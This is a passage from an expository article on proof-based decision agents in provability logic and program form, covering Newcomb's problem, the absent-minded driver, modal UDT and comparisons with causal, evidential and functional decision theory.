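Reasoning about PA from outside gives the same answer without the table. Suppose PA proved that the agent two-boxes. Then test 1 would succeed and the agent would one-box, so PA would have proved a falsehood. Suppose instead that PA proved that the agent one-boxes. Test 1 would fail, because a consistent system can't prove both A and ¬A, and test 2 would succeed. The agent would then two-box, so PA would again have proved a falsehood. Since PA is sound, it proves neither. Tests 1 and 2 therefore fail, and test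 3 makes the agent one-box.

This argument also shows that PA can't prove A. Löb's theorem gives the same result. The sentence □□⊥ → □⊥ has the form □X → X with X = □⊥, so PA proves it only if PA proves □⊥, which it doesn't. It is easy to prove that A is true, as Slepnev's slides state, but the proof needs an assumption that PA can't prove.

Assuming that PA is consistent isn't enough to rule out two-boxing. At rank 1, PA is consistent but proves that it is inconsistent. PA can prove □⊥ → A, because a proof of a contradiction would yield a proof of ¬A, which would make test 1 succeed. So if PA also proved □⊥, it would prove A. Test 2 would then succeed, and the agent would two-box and get only $1,000. Ruling this out requires assuming ¬□□⊥, which states that PA doesn't prove its own inconsistency.

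Changing the details of the tests affects the calculation more than the decision. Suppose the agent tests two-boxing before one-boxing at each outcome. If A is provable, the agent two-boxes immediately. Otherwise it one-boxes, whichever test determines the action. So A ↔ ¬□A, which is Gödel's sentence, true and unprovable. Suppose instead that the agent cares only about the million and follows the simple rule from the chocolate problem. Its outcome sentence, B2, is equivalent to A, so the problem is the same as the original chocolate offer, and A = ⊤. That agent also one-boxes, and PA can prove it. In Slepnev's version, PA cannot prove the decision because the agent also checks for the impossible outcome of getting both amounts.

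### The absent-minded driver

The next problem in the slides, adapted from a 1997 paper by Piccione and Rubinstein, involves chance. A driver has to pass two identical junctions on the way home and can continue or exit at each. The driver gets home only by continuing at the first and exiting at the second, but can't remember which junction is which. A driver who always did the same thing would never get home.

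To let the driver vary its behaviour, Slepnev has it see a coin flip at each junction. A₁ is true if it continues on heads, and A₂ is true if it continues on tails. Four outcome sentences say whether it gets home in each possible case, with 1 for heads and 2 for tails:

- U₁₁ ↔ ⊥ and U₂₂ ↔ ⊥. If both flips come out the same, the driver does the same thing twice and doesn't get home.
- U₁₂ ↔ A₁ ∧ ¬A₂. After heads and then tails, it gets home if it continues on heads and exits on tails.
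- U₂₁ ↔ ¬A₁ ∧ A₂. After tails and then heads, it needs the opposite strategy.

The best strategies are to continue on heads only or to continue on tails only. Each gets the driver home in one of the four equally likely cases. A biased coin wouldn't help, because a driver that continues with probability p at each junction gets home with probability p(1 − p), which has a maximum of 1/4 at p = 1/2.

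The agent prefers outcomes in which more of the four sentences are true. It first looks for a strategy that provably gets it home in all four cases, then in exactly three, and so on. For each number it tries the strategies in the same order: always continue, continue on heads only, continue on tails only, always exit.

No strategy gets the driver home in more than one case. A proof that some strategy gets it home in two or more cases would therefore amount to a proof that the driver doesn't use that strategy. If PA had such proofs, the driver would use the first strategy that had one, and PA would have proved a falsehood. So PA has no such proofs, and the tests for four, three and two cases all fail. The test for one case fails for "always continue" for the same reason. It succeeds for the next strategy, "continue on heads only", because PA can prove from the definitions that this strategy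 gets the driver home in exactly one case.

The ranks agree, though they take longer to settle than in Newcomb's problem:

| Rank | Strategy | A₁ | A₂ |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | always continue | true | true |
| 1 | continue on heads only | true | false |
| 2 | continue on tails only | false | true |
| 3 | always exit | false | false |
| 4 and above | continue on heads only | true | false |

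At ranks 0 to 3, the agent goes through its four strategies one by one. A strategy it hasn't used at any lower rank counts as provably unused, and therefore as provably perfect. By rank 4 it has used them all, and it settles on one that actually gets it home a quarter of the time.

The driver never has to estimate the probability that it is at the first junction, because the sentences A₁ and A₂ specify what it does on heads and on tails at either junction, and the outcome sentences take both junctions into account. This is the updateless idea from Dai's theory, in which the agent chooses its responses to all possible observations together, based on the outcome of the whole set.

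Ranking outcomes by expected value is easy in this problem because there are only four. In a comment on the 2014 post, Abram Demski noted that the procedure can handle probabilities in general if the outcome sentences describe expected values, but that exact expected values are very often intractable. He suggested that the agent instead look for provable lower bounds on expected value and take the action with the highest one.

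### Decision theories and decision problems as formulas

Nisan (2012), in *Formulas of arithmetic that behave like decision agents*, took an agent that Slepnev had written as a program with access to an oracle and rewrote it as a formula of arithmetic. The formula takes the Gödel number of a "world function", which fixes the payoffs, and chooses C or D ("cooperate" or "defect"). If PA proves that the formula chooses one of these, the formula chooses the other. Otherwise, it chooses C if, for some numbers a > b, PA proves that C leads to payoff a and D to payoff b. In all other cases, it chooses D.

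Nisan proved that if C always yields a and D always yields b, the agent chooses C exactly when a is greater than b. The proof assumes that PA stays consistent when its own consistency is added as an axiom. This is equivalent to ¬□□⊥, the assumption under which Slepnev's agent one-boxes, because adding ¬□⊥ to PA produces a contradiction exactly when PA proves □⊥. Nisan's agent has the same three levels as Slepnev's. It chooses D if PA is inconsistent, C if PA is consistent but proves its own inconsistency, and the better action otherwise.

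This agent is more limited than the one in the three-step procedure. It has only two actions, and it chooses C for its payoff only if PA proves an exact payoff for both. Alex Mennen, a commenter, proposed the weaker requirement that PA prove, for some number a, that C yields at least a and D yields at most a. Nisan left some questions open, including how to choose among more than two actions, how best to define "decision problem", and whether some theorem shows that the agent is optimal.

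Fallenstein's definitions, from the comments on *Using modal fixed points to formalize logical causality*, answer the question about decision problems. The full definitions use a₁ to aₘ for the actions and o₁ to oₙ for the outcomes.

- A decision theory is a set of m formulas F₁ to Fₘ, one for each action sentence. They can mention all the letters, but only inside □.
- A decision problem is a set of n formulas G₁ to Gₙ, one for each outcome sentence. They can mention only the action letters, inside □ or outside it.

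To find out what a theory does on a problem, we replace each outcome letter in the theory's formulas with the problem's formula for that outcome. This leaves only action letters, all inside □ because the outcome letters they replaced were. The fixed-point theorem then gives sentences A₁ to Aₘ that satisfy the resulting equations, and substituting these into G₁ to Gₙ gives the outcome. If outcome letters could appear outside □, such sentences might not exist. For example, on the problem o = a, a theory whose only formula is ¬o would need a sentence A with A ↔ ¬A.

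In Newcomb's problem, the prediction P can be eliminated because it is equivalent to A. The problem then consists of two formulas, G₁ = ¬a for the thousand and G₂ = a for the million. In both, a appears outside □, which the definition allows. A formula can also use □. For example, if the predictor fills box 2 only when PA proves that the agent one-boxes, then G₂ = □a.

Because the two definitions are separate, any theory has a definite result on any problem with the right number of letters. One can therefore compare two theories on the same problem, or ask whether one theory does best across a class of problems. Fallenstein also noted that the definitions put Slepnev's agent in the same framework as the players that Barasz and colleagues study in the Prisoner's Dilemma.

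### Modal UDT

Modal UDT expresses the three-step procedure using these definitions. It gives each available action its own sentence, and its formulas guarantee that exactly one of these sentences is true. It also has a sentence for each level of preference, with U₁ for the best outcome, U₂ for the next best, and so on. The decision problem must make exactly one of these preference sentences true.

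The agent starts with the best outcome and goes through its actions in order. If PA proves that an action implies that outcome, the agent takes the action and stops. If there is no such proof for any action, the agent does the same with the second-best outcome, and so on to the worst. If PA proves none of these implications, the agent takes action 1.

With two actions and two outcomes, there are four tests, in this order: □(A₁ → U₁), □(A₂ → U₁), □(A₁ → U₂) and □(A₂ → U₂). The agent takes action 2 if the first test to succeed is the second or the fourth:

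A₂ ↔ ¬□(A₁ → U₁) ∧ [□(A₂ → U₁) ∨ (¬□(A₁ → U₂) ∧ □(A₂ → U₂))].

In every other case it takes action 1, so A₁ ↔ ¬A₂.

Searching from best to worst selects the same action as listing all the provable implications and picking the best, because the first implication the search proves is the best one on the list. The two versions can differ when PA proves no implication, since Slepnev suggests making every action sentence false by default, while modal UDT takes action 1. In Newcomb's problem, neither agent uses its default. If one-boxing is action 1, modal UDT runs the tests in the same order as Slepnev's agent, and it one-boxes too.

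## The rule as a computer program that searches for proofs

Proof-based agents began as computer programs, as Slepnev's slides note. The agent in *What a reduction of “could” could look like* is the program agent() from the background section. It has its own source code and the source code of world(), the program that runs agent() and returns the payoff.

Newcomb's problem takes only a few lines in this form. Let 1 stand for one-boxing and 2 for two-boxing:

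```
def world():
    million = 1000000 if agent() == 1 else 0
    thousand = 1000 if agent() == 2 else 0
    return million + thousand
```

The first call to agent() is the prediction and the second is the actual choice. The agent decides as follows:

1. Check every possible proof up to some maximum length N, and keep each proven statement of the form "agent() = a implies world() = u".
2. Find the largest u among these statements, and return the a that goes with it.
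3. If there are no such statements, return a default value such as 0.

Here the search finds two short proofs. If agent() = 1, then million is 1,000,000 and thousand is 0, so world() returns 1,000,000. If agent() = 2, then million is 0 and thousand is 1,000, so world() returns 1,000. Neither proof uses any fact about how agent() works. Action 1 has the higher payoff, so the agent one-boxes.

The agent can't run world() to see what happens, because world() would run agent(), which would run world() again, and so on forever. The agent avoids this by searching for proofs about the source code of both programs. The search always finishes, because there are finitely many proofs of length up to N and each takes a finite time to check.

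### How a program can contain its own source code

The agent needs the text of world(), which includes the text of agent(). A program can't store a complete copy of itself as one long quotation, since the program would have to be longer than the quotation inside it. Programmers get around this with a technique called quining, after the philosopher W. V. Quine. This line of Python prints itself exactly:

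```
s = 's = %r; print(s %% s)'; print(s % s)
```

The string s is a template for the whole line, with %r marking where the string itself belongs. The expression s % s replaces %r with s, including its quotation marks, and turns the doubled percent sign into a single one, producing the full text of the program. An agent can build its own text in the same way and pass it to a proof search instead of printing it.

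The diagonal lemma uses the same trick, with a formula as the template and its Gödel number in place of the quoted string.

### Why the agent doesn't run into a contradiction

In Newcomb's problem the agent returns 1, so "agent() = 2" is false. A false statement implies anything, so the agent may seem able to prove "agent() = 2 implies world() = 1,000,000,000" and take both boxes.

Suppose the search did find a second outcome for two-boxing, so that it had proofs of both "agent() = 2 implies world() = 1000" and "agent() = 2 implies world() = 2000". Then:

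1. Together they prove that if agent() = 2, then 1000 = 2000. So PA proves that agent() does not return 2.
2. From this, PA proves "agent() = 2 implies world() = u" for every number u, including numbers far above 1,000,000.
3. The search finds some of these statements too. The largest u now goes with action 2, so the agent returns 2.
4. Since agent() has finished and returned 2, PA can verify the run and prove agent() = 2. This contradicts step 1, so PA is inconsistent.

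If PA refuted both actions, the agent would still return one of them, with the same result. So if PA is consistent, the search never finds two outcomes for one action. The argument assumes that N is large enough to allow the few extra lines in steps 1 and 2.

The argument also rules out a single wrong outcome if the search finds the right one too, because the two would form a contradictory pair. In the comments on a later post, *A model of UDT without proof limits* (2012), Slepnev says the idea behind the original algorithm was that the genuine proofs "kill" the misleading ones. This protection fails if N is too small for the search to reach the genuine proofs.

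PA proves that this agent doesn't return 2. One proof follows the run of agent() step by step until the program returns 1. But this proof has to go through the whole search, so it is longer than N and the search never reaches it.

PA can't show in a short proof that the agent has found the only two provable statements of the right form, because that depends on PA being consistent, and PA can't prove its own consistency. This rules out a shortcut that a commenter on the 2010 post asked about, in which the agent reasons that there are no other such statements, that action 1 has the larger number, and that it therefore won't return 2.

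Another commenter tried to describe the agent with a few axioms. One of them was that if "a implies w" and "b implies v" are both true, and w is greater than v, then the agent doesn't choose b. This axiom makes the theory inconsistent. In Newcomb's problem, it correctly implies that the agent doesn't take both boxes. But then "taking both boxes implies a billion" is true, because its premise is false. Since "taking one box implies a million" is also true, and a billion is greater than a million, the axiom also implies that the agent doesn't take one box. The real program avoids this problem because it acts only on implications that its search has proved, not on every true implication.

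Slepnev thinks the algorithm gives the word "could" a workable meaning. The agent considers returning 2 and works out what would follow, without ever discovering that returning 2 is inconsistent with its own code. He limits this claim to an agent's reasoning about its own actions, and says the method would "fail miserably" if one agent used it to reason about another.

### A predictor with different code

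In the program above, the predictor runs the agent itself. Vladimir Nesov's *Controlling Constant Programs* considers a predictor that runs a different program, agent2(), which is known to return the same number as agent() but may look nothing like it:

```
def world2():
    million = 1000000 if agent2() == 1 else 0
    thousand = 1000 if agent() == 2 else 0
    return million + thousand
```

An agent that looked only for its own name in this code would find one call, in the line about the thousand dollars. It would conclude that its choice affects whether it gets the thousand and has no effect on the million.

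Nesov makes the temptation stronger with a third program, world3(action), which receives the agent's choice as an input. The predictor is still agent2(), inside the program. An agent that treats this input as the only thing it controls would reason like this:

| Value of agent2() | Result if action = 1 | Result if action = 2 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 1,000,000 | 1,001,000 |
| 2 | 0 | 1,000 |

In both rows, action 2 pays 1,000 more. So the agent takes both boxes, agent2() also returns 2, and the agent gets 1,000. The top right and bottom left cells can never occur, because agent() and agent2() always return the same number.

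Nesov's remedy is to replace the input with the agent's code, which gives the program world3(agent()), and then to discard the information about where the code was inserted. This program is equivalent to world2(). The agent now has to work out for itself how the result depends on its choice.

The proof search can do this if it can prove that agent() = agent2(). Then agent() = 1 implies that agent2() = 1 and world2() returns 1,000,000, while agent() = 2 implies that agent2() = 2 and world2() returns 1,000. The agent therefore one-boxes, as it did with the original program. In a comment on the 2010 post, Nesov has the agent know its own code only in a third form, agent3(). The world program then doesn't contain the agent's code, so the agent has to prove every link between them.

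Nesov calls a statement that justifies an action a "moral argument", though it has nothing to do with ethics. For world2(), the moral argument for one-boxing is

[agent() = 1 → world2() = 1,000,000] and [agent() = 2 → world2() = 1,000].

Once the agent acts on this statement, the half about the action it didn't choose has a false premise, so that half implies nothing about what world2() returns. The half about the chosen action has a true premise, so its conclusion is true. By returning 1, the agent also determines that world2() returns 1,000,000.

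### Should a problem state what depends on the choice?

Decision problems usually come with a list of options and their results. Nesov thinks this list is unnecessary and can do harm, as world3(action) shows. On his account, a problem needs only definitions of the agent and the world. The agent infers how the world depends on its action and what the alternatives would be like. Only the actual world needs a value, because the values of the alternatives follow from the moral arguments.

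Several commenters asked whether the proof search was worth the trouble. For the original world(), an agent could replace each call to agent() with 1, run the program, do the same with 2, and pick the action with the better result. Slepnev agreed that this works when all the calls are easy to find. But in the comments on the 2012 post, he pointed out that there are many ways to turn a program without inputs into one that takes the agent as an input. The new program could ignore its input and repeat the original code, or it could replace one copy of the agent and miss a second copy that has slightly different code. Choosing the right program requires knowing which parts of the world depend on the agent, which is what the proof search was meant to find out.

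Benson-Tilsen (2014) similarly concedes in *UDT with known search order* that if the result depends only on which action the agent takes, the agent only needs to search for proofs about what each possible policy would earn. He has the agent search for proofs about itself anyway, because he wants to understand agents that can use logic to recognise their own copies.

Proof search works here only if it finds a proof that the copies agree, which Slepnev calls "a very strong condition", although it can be met. No general method can tell, for every pair of programs, whether they return the same output. If agent2() always matches agent() but no proof of this fits within the length limit, the agent misses the connection too.

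The method also depends on how the world program is written. One commenter objected that two programs can return the same value but differ in what an agent with limited resources can prove about them. Nesov agreed that the way the program defines its value matters, not the value itself. For example, in Newcomb's problem, world() returns 1,000,000 because the agent one-boxes. A program that consists only of the instruction "return 1000000" returns the same value but gives the agent nothing to decide.

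Nesov calls this influence ambient control. Part of the agent's task is to discover what its decision affects, which could be its own body, a predictor, or a program that shares no code with it. LessWrong's entry on *Ambient decision theory* describes the theory as a variant of updateless decision theory (UDT) that uses first-order logic in place of Wei Dai's unspecified "mathematical intuition module". The entry separates this from UDT's other main idea, that an agent shouldn't use its observations to rule out situations that its choice still affects.

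An agent without inputs can still respond to what it sees if, as Nesov proposes, its output is itself a program that takes observations as inputs. Like the absent-minded driver, the agent then makes a single choice, in this case a rule of the form "if I see this, do that".

### Three versions of the rule

The rule now has three forms. The first is the program with a length limit. The second is the program with a provability oracle, an idealised device that correctly determines whether a given sentence is provable. The third is the set of formulas in provability logic from the previous two sections.

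| | Search up to length N | Provability oracle | Provability logic |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Can a mechanical procedure find the agent's choice? | yes, by running the program | not in general | yes |
| Cost | grows exponentially with N | no computer can provide the oracle | can be high for long formulas |
| Worlds it can describe | any program that halts | programs, including ones that use the oracle | combinations of actions and statements about provability |
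| What is left arbitrary | the proof system and N | the proof system | the proof system |

Slepnev introduced the oracle version, which he developed with Nesov, in *A model of UDT with a halting oracle* (2011). A halting oracle determines whether a given program ever stops. It can therefore determine whether a sentence is provable, because a program that searches for a proof and stops when it finds one will stop exactly when a proof exists. The agent first applies the chicken rule, immediately taking any action that PA proves it won't take. If there is no such action, it looks for a number u for each action such that PA proves that taking the action implies utility u. If some action has no such number, the agent gives up. Otherwise, it takes the action with the highest u.

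According to Slepnev's slides, this version is equivalent to the one with sentences of arithmetic. Each question to the oracle has the form "Is X provable?", and the answer is yes exactly when □X is true. The agent also has to compare numbers. *Rational vs. real utilities in the cousin_it-Nesov model of UDT*, a post from January 2012, notes that this works for whole numbers and fractions, but that the algorithm as written can fail for real numbers, because even an oracle may not be able to tell which of two real numbers is larger.

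The slides call the length-limited search only "almost" equivalent to the other two. The limit replaces □X with "X has a proof of length at most N", which PA can always prove or refute by checking every candidate proof. PA can therefore prove what the bounded agent does in Newcomb's problem, but not what the agent made of sentences does.

Much of the earlier reasoning still works with a limit. Slepnev, posting as Cousin it, in *AI cooperation in practice*, worked out the case of a program that returns 1 if it finds a proof, within its limit N, that it returns 1. This is the program version of the sentence H that asserts its own provability. H is true by Löb's theorem, and the program does return 1. The proof uses a sentence L, which states that if L has a proof of length at most n, then the program returns 1. It goes as follows:

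1. Suppose that L has a proof of length at most n. A somewhat longer proof shows that this is so.
2. Combining that proof with L gives a proof that the program returns 1.
3. If N is large enough, the program finds this proof and returns 1.
4. Steps 1 to 3 show that if L has a proof of length at most n, the program returns 1. That is what L states, so they amount to a proof of L.
5. If n is at least the length of that proof, the condition in L holds, and the program returns 1.

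A commenter on the *AI cooperation in practice* post asked whether step 5 could always be satisfied. The proof of L mentions the limits n and N, so raising them might make the proof longer, and it might never fit. Slepnev's rough answer was that the proof's length depends on how hard the limits are to describe, not on their size, and even an enormous number can have a very short description.

The "almost" in the slides is an informal judgement. In 2021, Barasz and colleagues added a note to their paper on the Prisoner's Dilemma saying that the versions of their results for agents with limited resources had not yet been proved.

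The search takes too much computation to be practical. For a related problem with two programs, Slepnev guessed that the proof would have a length of about 10,000, so a program trying every candidate in turn would check about 2¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ of them. Another commenter estimated that a home computer could search proofs up to a length of about 50, a worldwide network of computers about 100, and a computer the size of the universe about 500. A search guided by good guesses would be faster. Slepnev also suggested that a more realistic agent might accept proofs from elsewhere, such as books on game theory, instead of searching for them.

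Provability logic takes much less computation for short formulas, and the rank tables in the previous sections needed only a few rows. But it can describe only simple worlds. A program can pay out if the number of primes below 10¹⁰⁰⁰ is even. Provability logic would have to represent that condition as a single letter with no internal structure, and couldn't determine whether it was true.

The length limit also raises a theoretical problem, which Slepnev gave as a reason for moving to an oracle. He called N a "magic constant" because nothing in the world program determines what it should be. If N is too small, the agent may miss the proofs it needs. How large N has to be depends on the world and even on the notation, since a perverse formal language could use an astronomically long string of symbols for the number 1. Two agents that differ only in N can therefore make different choices in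 the same world.

Removing the limit from an ordinary program doesn't solve this. The program either waits until it has seen every proof and never acts, or acts on the first proofs it finds, in which case its choice depends on the order of the search and a misleading proof may come first. The 2012 model avoids a fixed limit by making the length of the search depend on the length of the proofs it finds. An agent with an oracle has no search order or cut-off. If PA proves what each action leads to, the agent takes the action PA proves best.

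## How the rule differs from causal and evidential decision theory

The proof-based agent takes one box in Newcomb's problem. Philosophers have argued whether that is the right choice since Robert Nozick published the problem in 1969. The two main positions are causal decision theory, which recommends taking both boxes, and evidential decision theory, which recommends taking one. Under both theories and the proof-based rule, the agent considers what happens if it takes a given action, but the meaning of "if" differs.

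### Three ways to score an action

Causal and evidential decision theory both use expected utility. To score an action a, the agent multiplies the value u(o) of each possible outcome o by the probability of o if it does a, and adds up the results:

score(a) = Σ P(o if a) × u(o).

In evidential decision theory, P(o if a) is the ordinary conditional probability

P(o | a) = P(o and a) / P(a).

This is the probability the agent would assign to o if it learned that it had done a. The best action is therefore the one the agent would be most pleased to learn it had done.

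Causal decision theory uses P(o | do(a)), the probability of o after an intervention that sets the action to a. In Judea Pearl's version, the agent has a graph with an arrow from each cause to its effects. To intervene, it cuts the arrows leading into its action, sets the action to a, and recalculates only what lies downstream. Arbital's *Introduction to Logical Decision Theory for Computer Scientists* borrows an example from Pearl in which the season affects both the rain and a sprinkler, and either can wet the pavement. Seeing the sprinkler running is evidence about the season, but switching it on by hand is not, though it still wets the pavement.

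In such a graph, the probability of a full set of values x₁ to xₙ is the product of the probabilities of each value given its direct causes. An intervention on xⱼ drops one factor from the product, the one that says how xⱼ normally comes about:

P(x₁, …, xₙ | do(xⱼ)) = ∏ P(xᵢ | direct causes of xᵢ), for all i except j.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* describes another formulation, in which David Lewis averages an action's utility over "dependency hypotheses", each a full account of how the things the agent cares about depend causally on its action. His formula is Σ P(K) × u(K and a), where the probability of each hypothesis K is the same for every action a. In cases like Newcomb's problem, this gives the same advice as the other versions of causal decision theory.

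The proof-based rule uses no probabilities:

score(a) = the best outcome o for which PA proves "agent() = a → world() = o".

Evidential and causal decision theory use different kinds of "if". In a standard example, given that someone shot Kennedy, it is safe to say that if Oswald didn't, somebody else did, but much less safe to say that if Oswald hadn't, somebody else would have. Evidential theory uses the first kind of "if", and causal theory uses the second. The proof-based rule uses the "if" of formal logic (→) and requires a proof that the action implies the outcome.

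### Newcomb's problem with a fixed chance of a full box

Yudkowsky and Soares (2017), in *Functional Decision Theory*, consider a predictor that is right 99% of the time. The evidential scores are:

- one-boxing: 0.99 × 1,000,000 + 0.01 × 0 = 990,000
- two-boxing: 0.99 × 1,000 + 0.01 × 1,001,000 = 11,000

With these amounts of money, one-boxing has the higher evidential score whenever the predictor is more than 50.05% accurate.

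In the causal graph, no arrow runs from the choice to the contents of box 2, so an intervention on the choice leaves the probability p that the box is full unchanged:

- one-boxing: 1,000,000p
- two-boxing: 1,001,000p + 1,000(1 − p) = 1,000,000p + 1,000

Two-boxing scores 1,000 more than one-boxing for every value of p. A causal agent that understands this can tell that it will two-box and that the predictor has probably left the box empty. That makes p small but doesn't change the 1,000 difference.

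The proof-based agent doesn't need a value for p, because when a perfect predictor runs the agent's own program, PA proves the payoff of each choice.

### A Prisoner's Dilemma against an identical program

In the Prisoner's Dilemma, two players each choose to cooperate (C) or defect (D) without communicating. Soares and Fallenstein give each player 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 3 and the other player gets 0. In their version, both players run the same deterministic program, and both know this.

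The players' choices have no causal effect on each other. Let p be the probability that the opponent cooperates. Causal decision theory then gives:

- cooperating: 2p + 0(1 − p) = 2p
- defecting: 3p + 1(1 − p) = 2p + 1

So the causal agent defects, its copy does too, and each gets 1. An evidential agent is certain that its copy will make the same choice. It expects 2 from cooperating and 1 from defecting, so it cooperates.

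For the proof-based agent, the game is a short program:

```
def world():
    return payoff(agent(), agent())
```

Both calls return the same move, so PA proves that C implies 2 and D implies 1. The agent first tries the best outcome, 3. As in Newcomb's problem, the soundness of PA rules out a proof that either move leads to this impossible outcome. The agent then tries 2, finds the proof for C, and cooperates.

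Soares and Fallenstein object that causal theory holds one player's move constant while changing the other's, even though the two moves logically cannot differ. Causal theorists reply that cooperating is only a sign that the other player cooperates and does not cause them to.

In both problems, p doesn't affect the causal agent's choice. It does in Death in Damascus, a problem that Allan Gibbard and William Harper made famous. Death, a perfect predictor, will be waiting tomorrow in whichever city the agent chooses, Damascus or Aleppo. In Yudkowsky and Soares's version, survival is worth 1,000,000 and fleeing to Aleppo costs 1,000. If q is the probability that Death will be in Damascus, the causal scores are:

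- staying: 1,000,000(1 − q)
- fleeing: 1,000,000q − 1,000

An agent that expects to stay should think q is close to 1, which makes fleeing look better. Once it expects to flee, staying looks better. The scores are equal only at q = 0.5005. Some causal theorists have the agent settle there and choose at random, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes the general problem as open. A proof-based agent avoids this problem and stays, because PA proves that staying yields 0 and fleeing yields −1,000.

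### Correlation without a logical connection

Evidential theory has most trouble with medical versions of Newcomb's problem, where a health condition causes both a behaviour and a bad outcome. Arbital uses toxoplasmosis, an infection people can catch from cats, and supposes that it makes people fonder of cats. (Scientists once believed this, but the finding may not have replicated.) An agent meets a cat that a vet has declared free of the parasite. The agent has a 10% chance of being infected, but an observer who saw the agent pet the cat would raise that estimate to 20%. Being healthy is worth 100, being infected is worth 0, and petting the cat adds 1.

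The evidential score for petting is 0.8 × 100 + 1 = 81. The overall 10% chance is an average over people who pet the cat and people who don't, so the chance for people who don't must be below 10%. Not petting therefore scores above 90, and the evidential agent doesn't pet the cat. The causal agent uses 10% as the chance either way, gets 91 for petting and 90 for not petting, and pets the cat. Most decision theorists think petting is the right choice. Arbital still criticizes the causal agent's numbers, because agents who pet the cat average 81, not 91.

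PA doesn't prove "if the agent pets the cat, the agent is infected", because the definition of the infection doesn't depend on the agent's choice. It also doesn't prove a single final outcome for either action, since the outcome also depends on whether the agent is infected. But if world() returns an expected value, with the 10% chance as part of the program, PA proves that petting implies a value of 91 and not petting implies 90, so the agent pets the cat.

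This answer depends on how the programmer writes world(). A careless programmer could make the chance of infection a function of the action, 20% for petting and less for not petting, and the proof-based agent would then avoid the cat. So the programmer still has to distinguish between an action causing an infection and being evidence of one.

Evidential theorists have a reply to medical cases, the "tickle defence", due mainly to Ellery Eells. The infection affects the choice by making the agent fond of cats, and the agent can notice this fondness (the "tickle") before it chooses. Once it has taken the fondness into account, petting the cat gives no further evidence of infection, so the evidential agent pets the cat too. The main objection, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, is that some agents don't know their own beliefs and desires, or don't act on them, and a theory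 of rational choice should cover these agents as well.

Yudkowsky and Soares are also sympathetic to evidential theory on the smoking lesion, the best-known medical case, in which a lesion causes both a love of smoking and cancer. They point out that in a population of evidential agents nobody would smoke, so smoking and the lesion wouldn't be correlated. They recommend that philosophers abandon the example, and they offer a case in which the tickle defence doesn't help.

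In that case, a perfect and honest predictor learns whether a house has termites, which would cost its owner 1,000,000. It sends the owner a letter asking for 1,000 in just two situations: the house is free of termites and the owner will pay, or the house has termites and the owner won't pay. After reading the letter, an evidential agent concludes that paying means no termites and refusing means termites, so it pays. But paying doesn't get rid of termites. If t is the chance of termites, an agent that always pays loses 1,000,000t + 1,000(1 − t) on average, and one that always refuses loses 1,000,000t. Causal agents refuse, and a proof-based agent that chooses a policy for responding to letters also refuses if world() returns these averages.

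### A predictor that is right 80% of the time

Soares and Fallenstein also consider a Prisoner's Dilemma in which the opponent makes the same move as the agent 80% of the time and the opposite move otherwise. The causal sums are still 2p and 2p + 1, so the causal agent defects. The evidential sums are:

- cooperating: 0.8 × 2 + 0.2 × 0 = 1.6
- defecting: 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 3 = 1.4

The evidential agent cooperates, and would do so for any match rate above 75%.

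The proof-based rule, as it stands, gives no useful answer. PA proves that cooperating leads to 2 or 0 and that defecting leads to 1 or 3, but it doesn't prove which of the two outcomes either action leads to. All the agent's tests therefore fail, and it takes its default action. In Soares and Fallenstein's version, the default is the action that comes first alphabetically, so the agent cooperates only because C comes before D.

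Expected values solve this problem too. If world() returns 80% of the payoff against a copy plus 20% of the payoff against an opposite, PA proves that cooperating implies an expected payoff of 1.6 and defecting implies 1.4. This works because the opponent consists of an exact copy of the agent and a source of randomness unrelated to the agent.

With many predictors, an agent may be unable to prove how the prediction relates to its choice. Soares and Fallenstein imagine an AI system playing against its own programmers, who know its inner workings and can predict its move with 90% accuracy. The programmers might be using a rough model of the system, and PA might prove nothing about how the model's output relates to the system's actual choice. The system would then need to know how likely each prediction is, given the logical fact that it takes a certain action. But for every action it doesn't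 take, the statement that it takes that action is a logical falsehood with probability zero, and Soares and Fallenstein know of no satisfactory way to condition on it.

### Why the rule often agrees with evidential theory

Suppose that PA proves a → o, and that an agent is certain of everything PA proves. It then gives "a and not o" probability zero, so P(o and a) = P(a). If P(a) is above zero, it follows that

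P(o | a) = P(o and a) / P(a) = 1.

If the agent gives every action some probability, and each action provably implies an outcome, evidential theory and the proof-based rule give every action the same score. They therefore agree about Newcomb's problem with a perfect predictor and about the game against an identical program. Proof is the strongest form of evidence, but evidential theory also counts weaker evidence, so it handles the 80% opponent without any changes but gets the cat example wrong.

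The two also differ when an action has probability zero, because the evidential formula then divides by zero. Yudkowsky and Soares describe an agent choosing between a $1 bill and a $100 bill. If the agent is certain that it will take the $1, it can't evaluate taking the $100, so it takes the $1. The usual answer is that nobody is completely certain, since a cosmic ray might hit the agent's brain and reverse its choice. Yudkowsky and Soares reply by supposing that anyone this happens to must pay $1,000 for a hospital check-up. An agent that is almost sure it will take the $1 then expects to take the $100 only if a ray has hit it. Taking the $100 therefore seems to lose it $900, so the agent still takes the $1.

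The proof-based agent takes the $100 in the simple version of this choice, because PA proves what each bill is worth from the definition of world(), without using any expectation about what the agent will do. But the agent faces a matching danger. If PA proves that the agent won't take an action, then by the principle of explosion it also proves that taking the action implies every possible score, so the action has every score rather than no score.

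Some philosophers deny that an agent can have probabilities for its own actions while it is still choosing. Isaac Levi argued that deliberation "crowds out" prediction. James Joyce replied that causal decision theory doesn't need such probabilities, though it can allow them. Slepnev's agent in Newcomb's problem is close to what Levi had in mind, since PA proves neither that it one-boxes nor that it two-boxes.

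### A graph with a node for the algorithm

Another way to represent logical dependence is to keep Pearl's graphs but change the point of intervention. *Functional Decision Theory in an Evolutionary Environment (2020)* argues that causal decision theory has trouble with predictors because the agent's graph has a node for its action but none for the decision function that produces the action. The graph therefore can't show that someone else's behaviour depends on the same function.

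Functional decision theory adds this node. If F is the output of the agent's decision function, the agent chooses the a that maximises

E(u | do(F = a)),

which is the expected utility after setting the function's output, rather than the physical action, to a. In Newcomb's problem, arrows run from F to both the action and the prediction. With a 99% accurate predictor, the scores are 990,000 for one-boxing and 11,000 for two-boxing, the same as in evidential theory. In the cat problem, F affects the petting but not the infection, so the agent pets the cat.

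Yudkowsky and Soares call this relation subjunctive dependence. It links the displays of two calculators working out the same sum, like the ones on Mars and Venus in Yudkowsky's 2009 post. But if both calculators happen to be pink, neither colour depends on the other.

| Problem | Causal | Evidential, without the tickle defence | Functional | Proof-based |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Newcomb's problem, perfect predictor | two boxes | one box | one box | one box |
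| Identical program | defect | cooperate | cooperate | cooperate |
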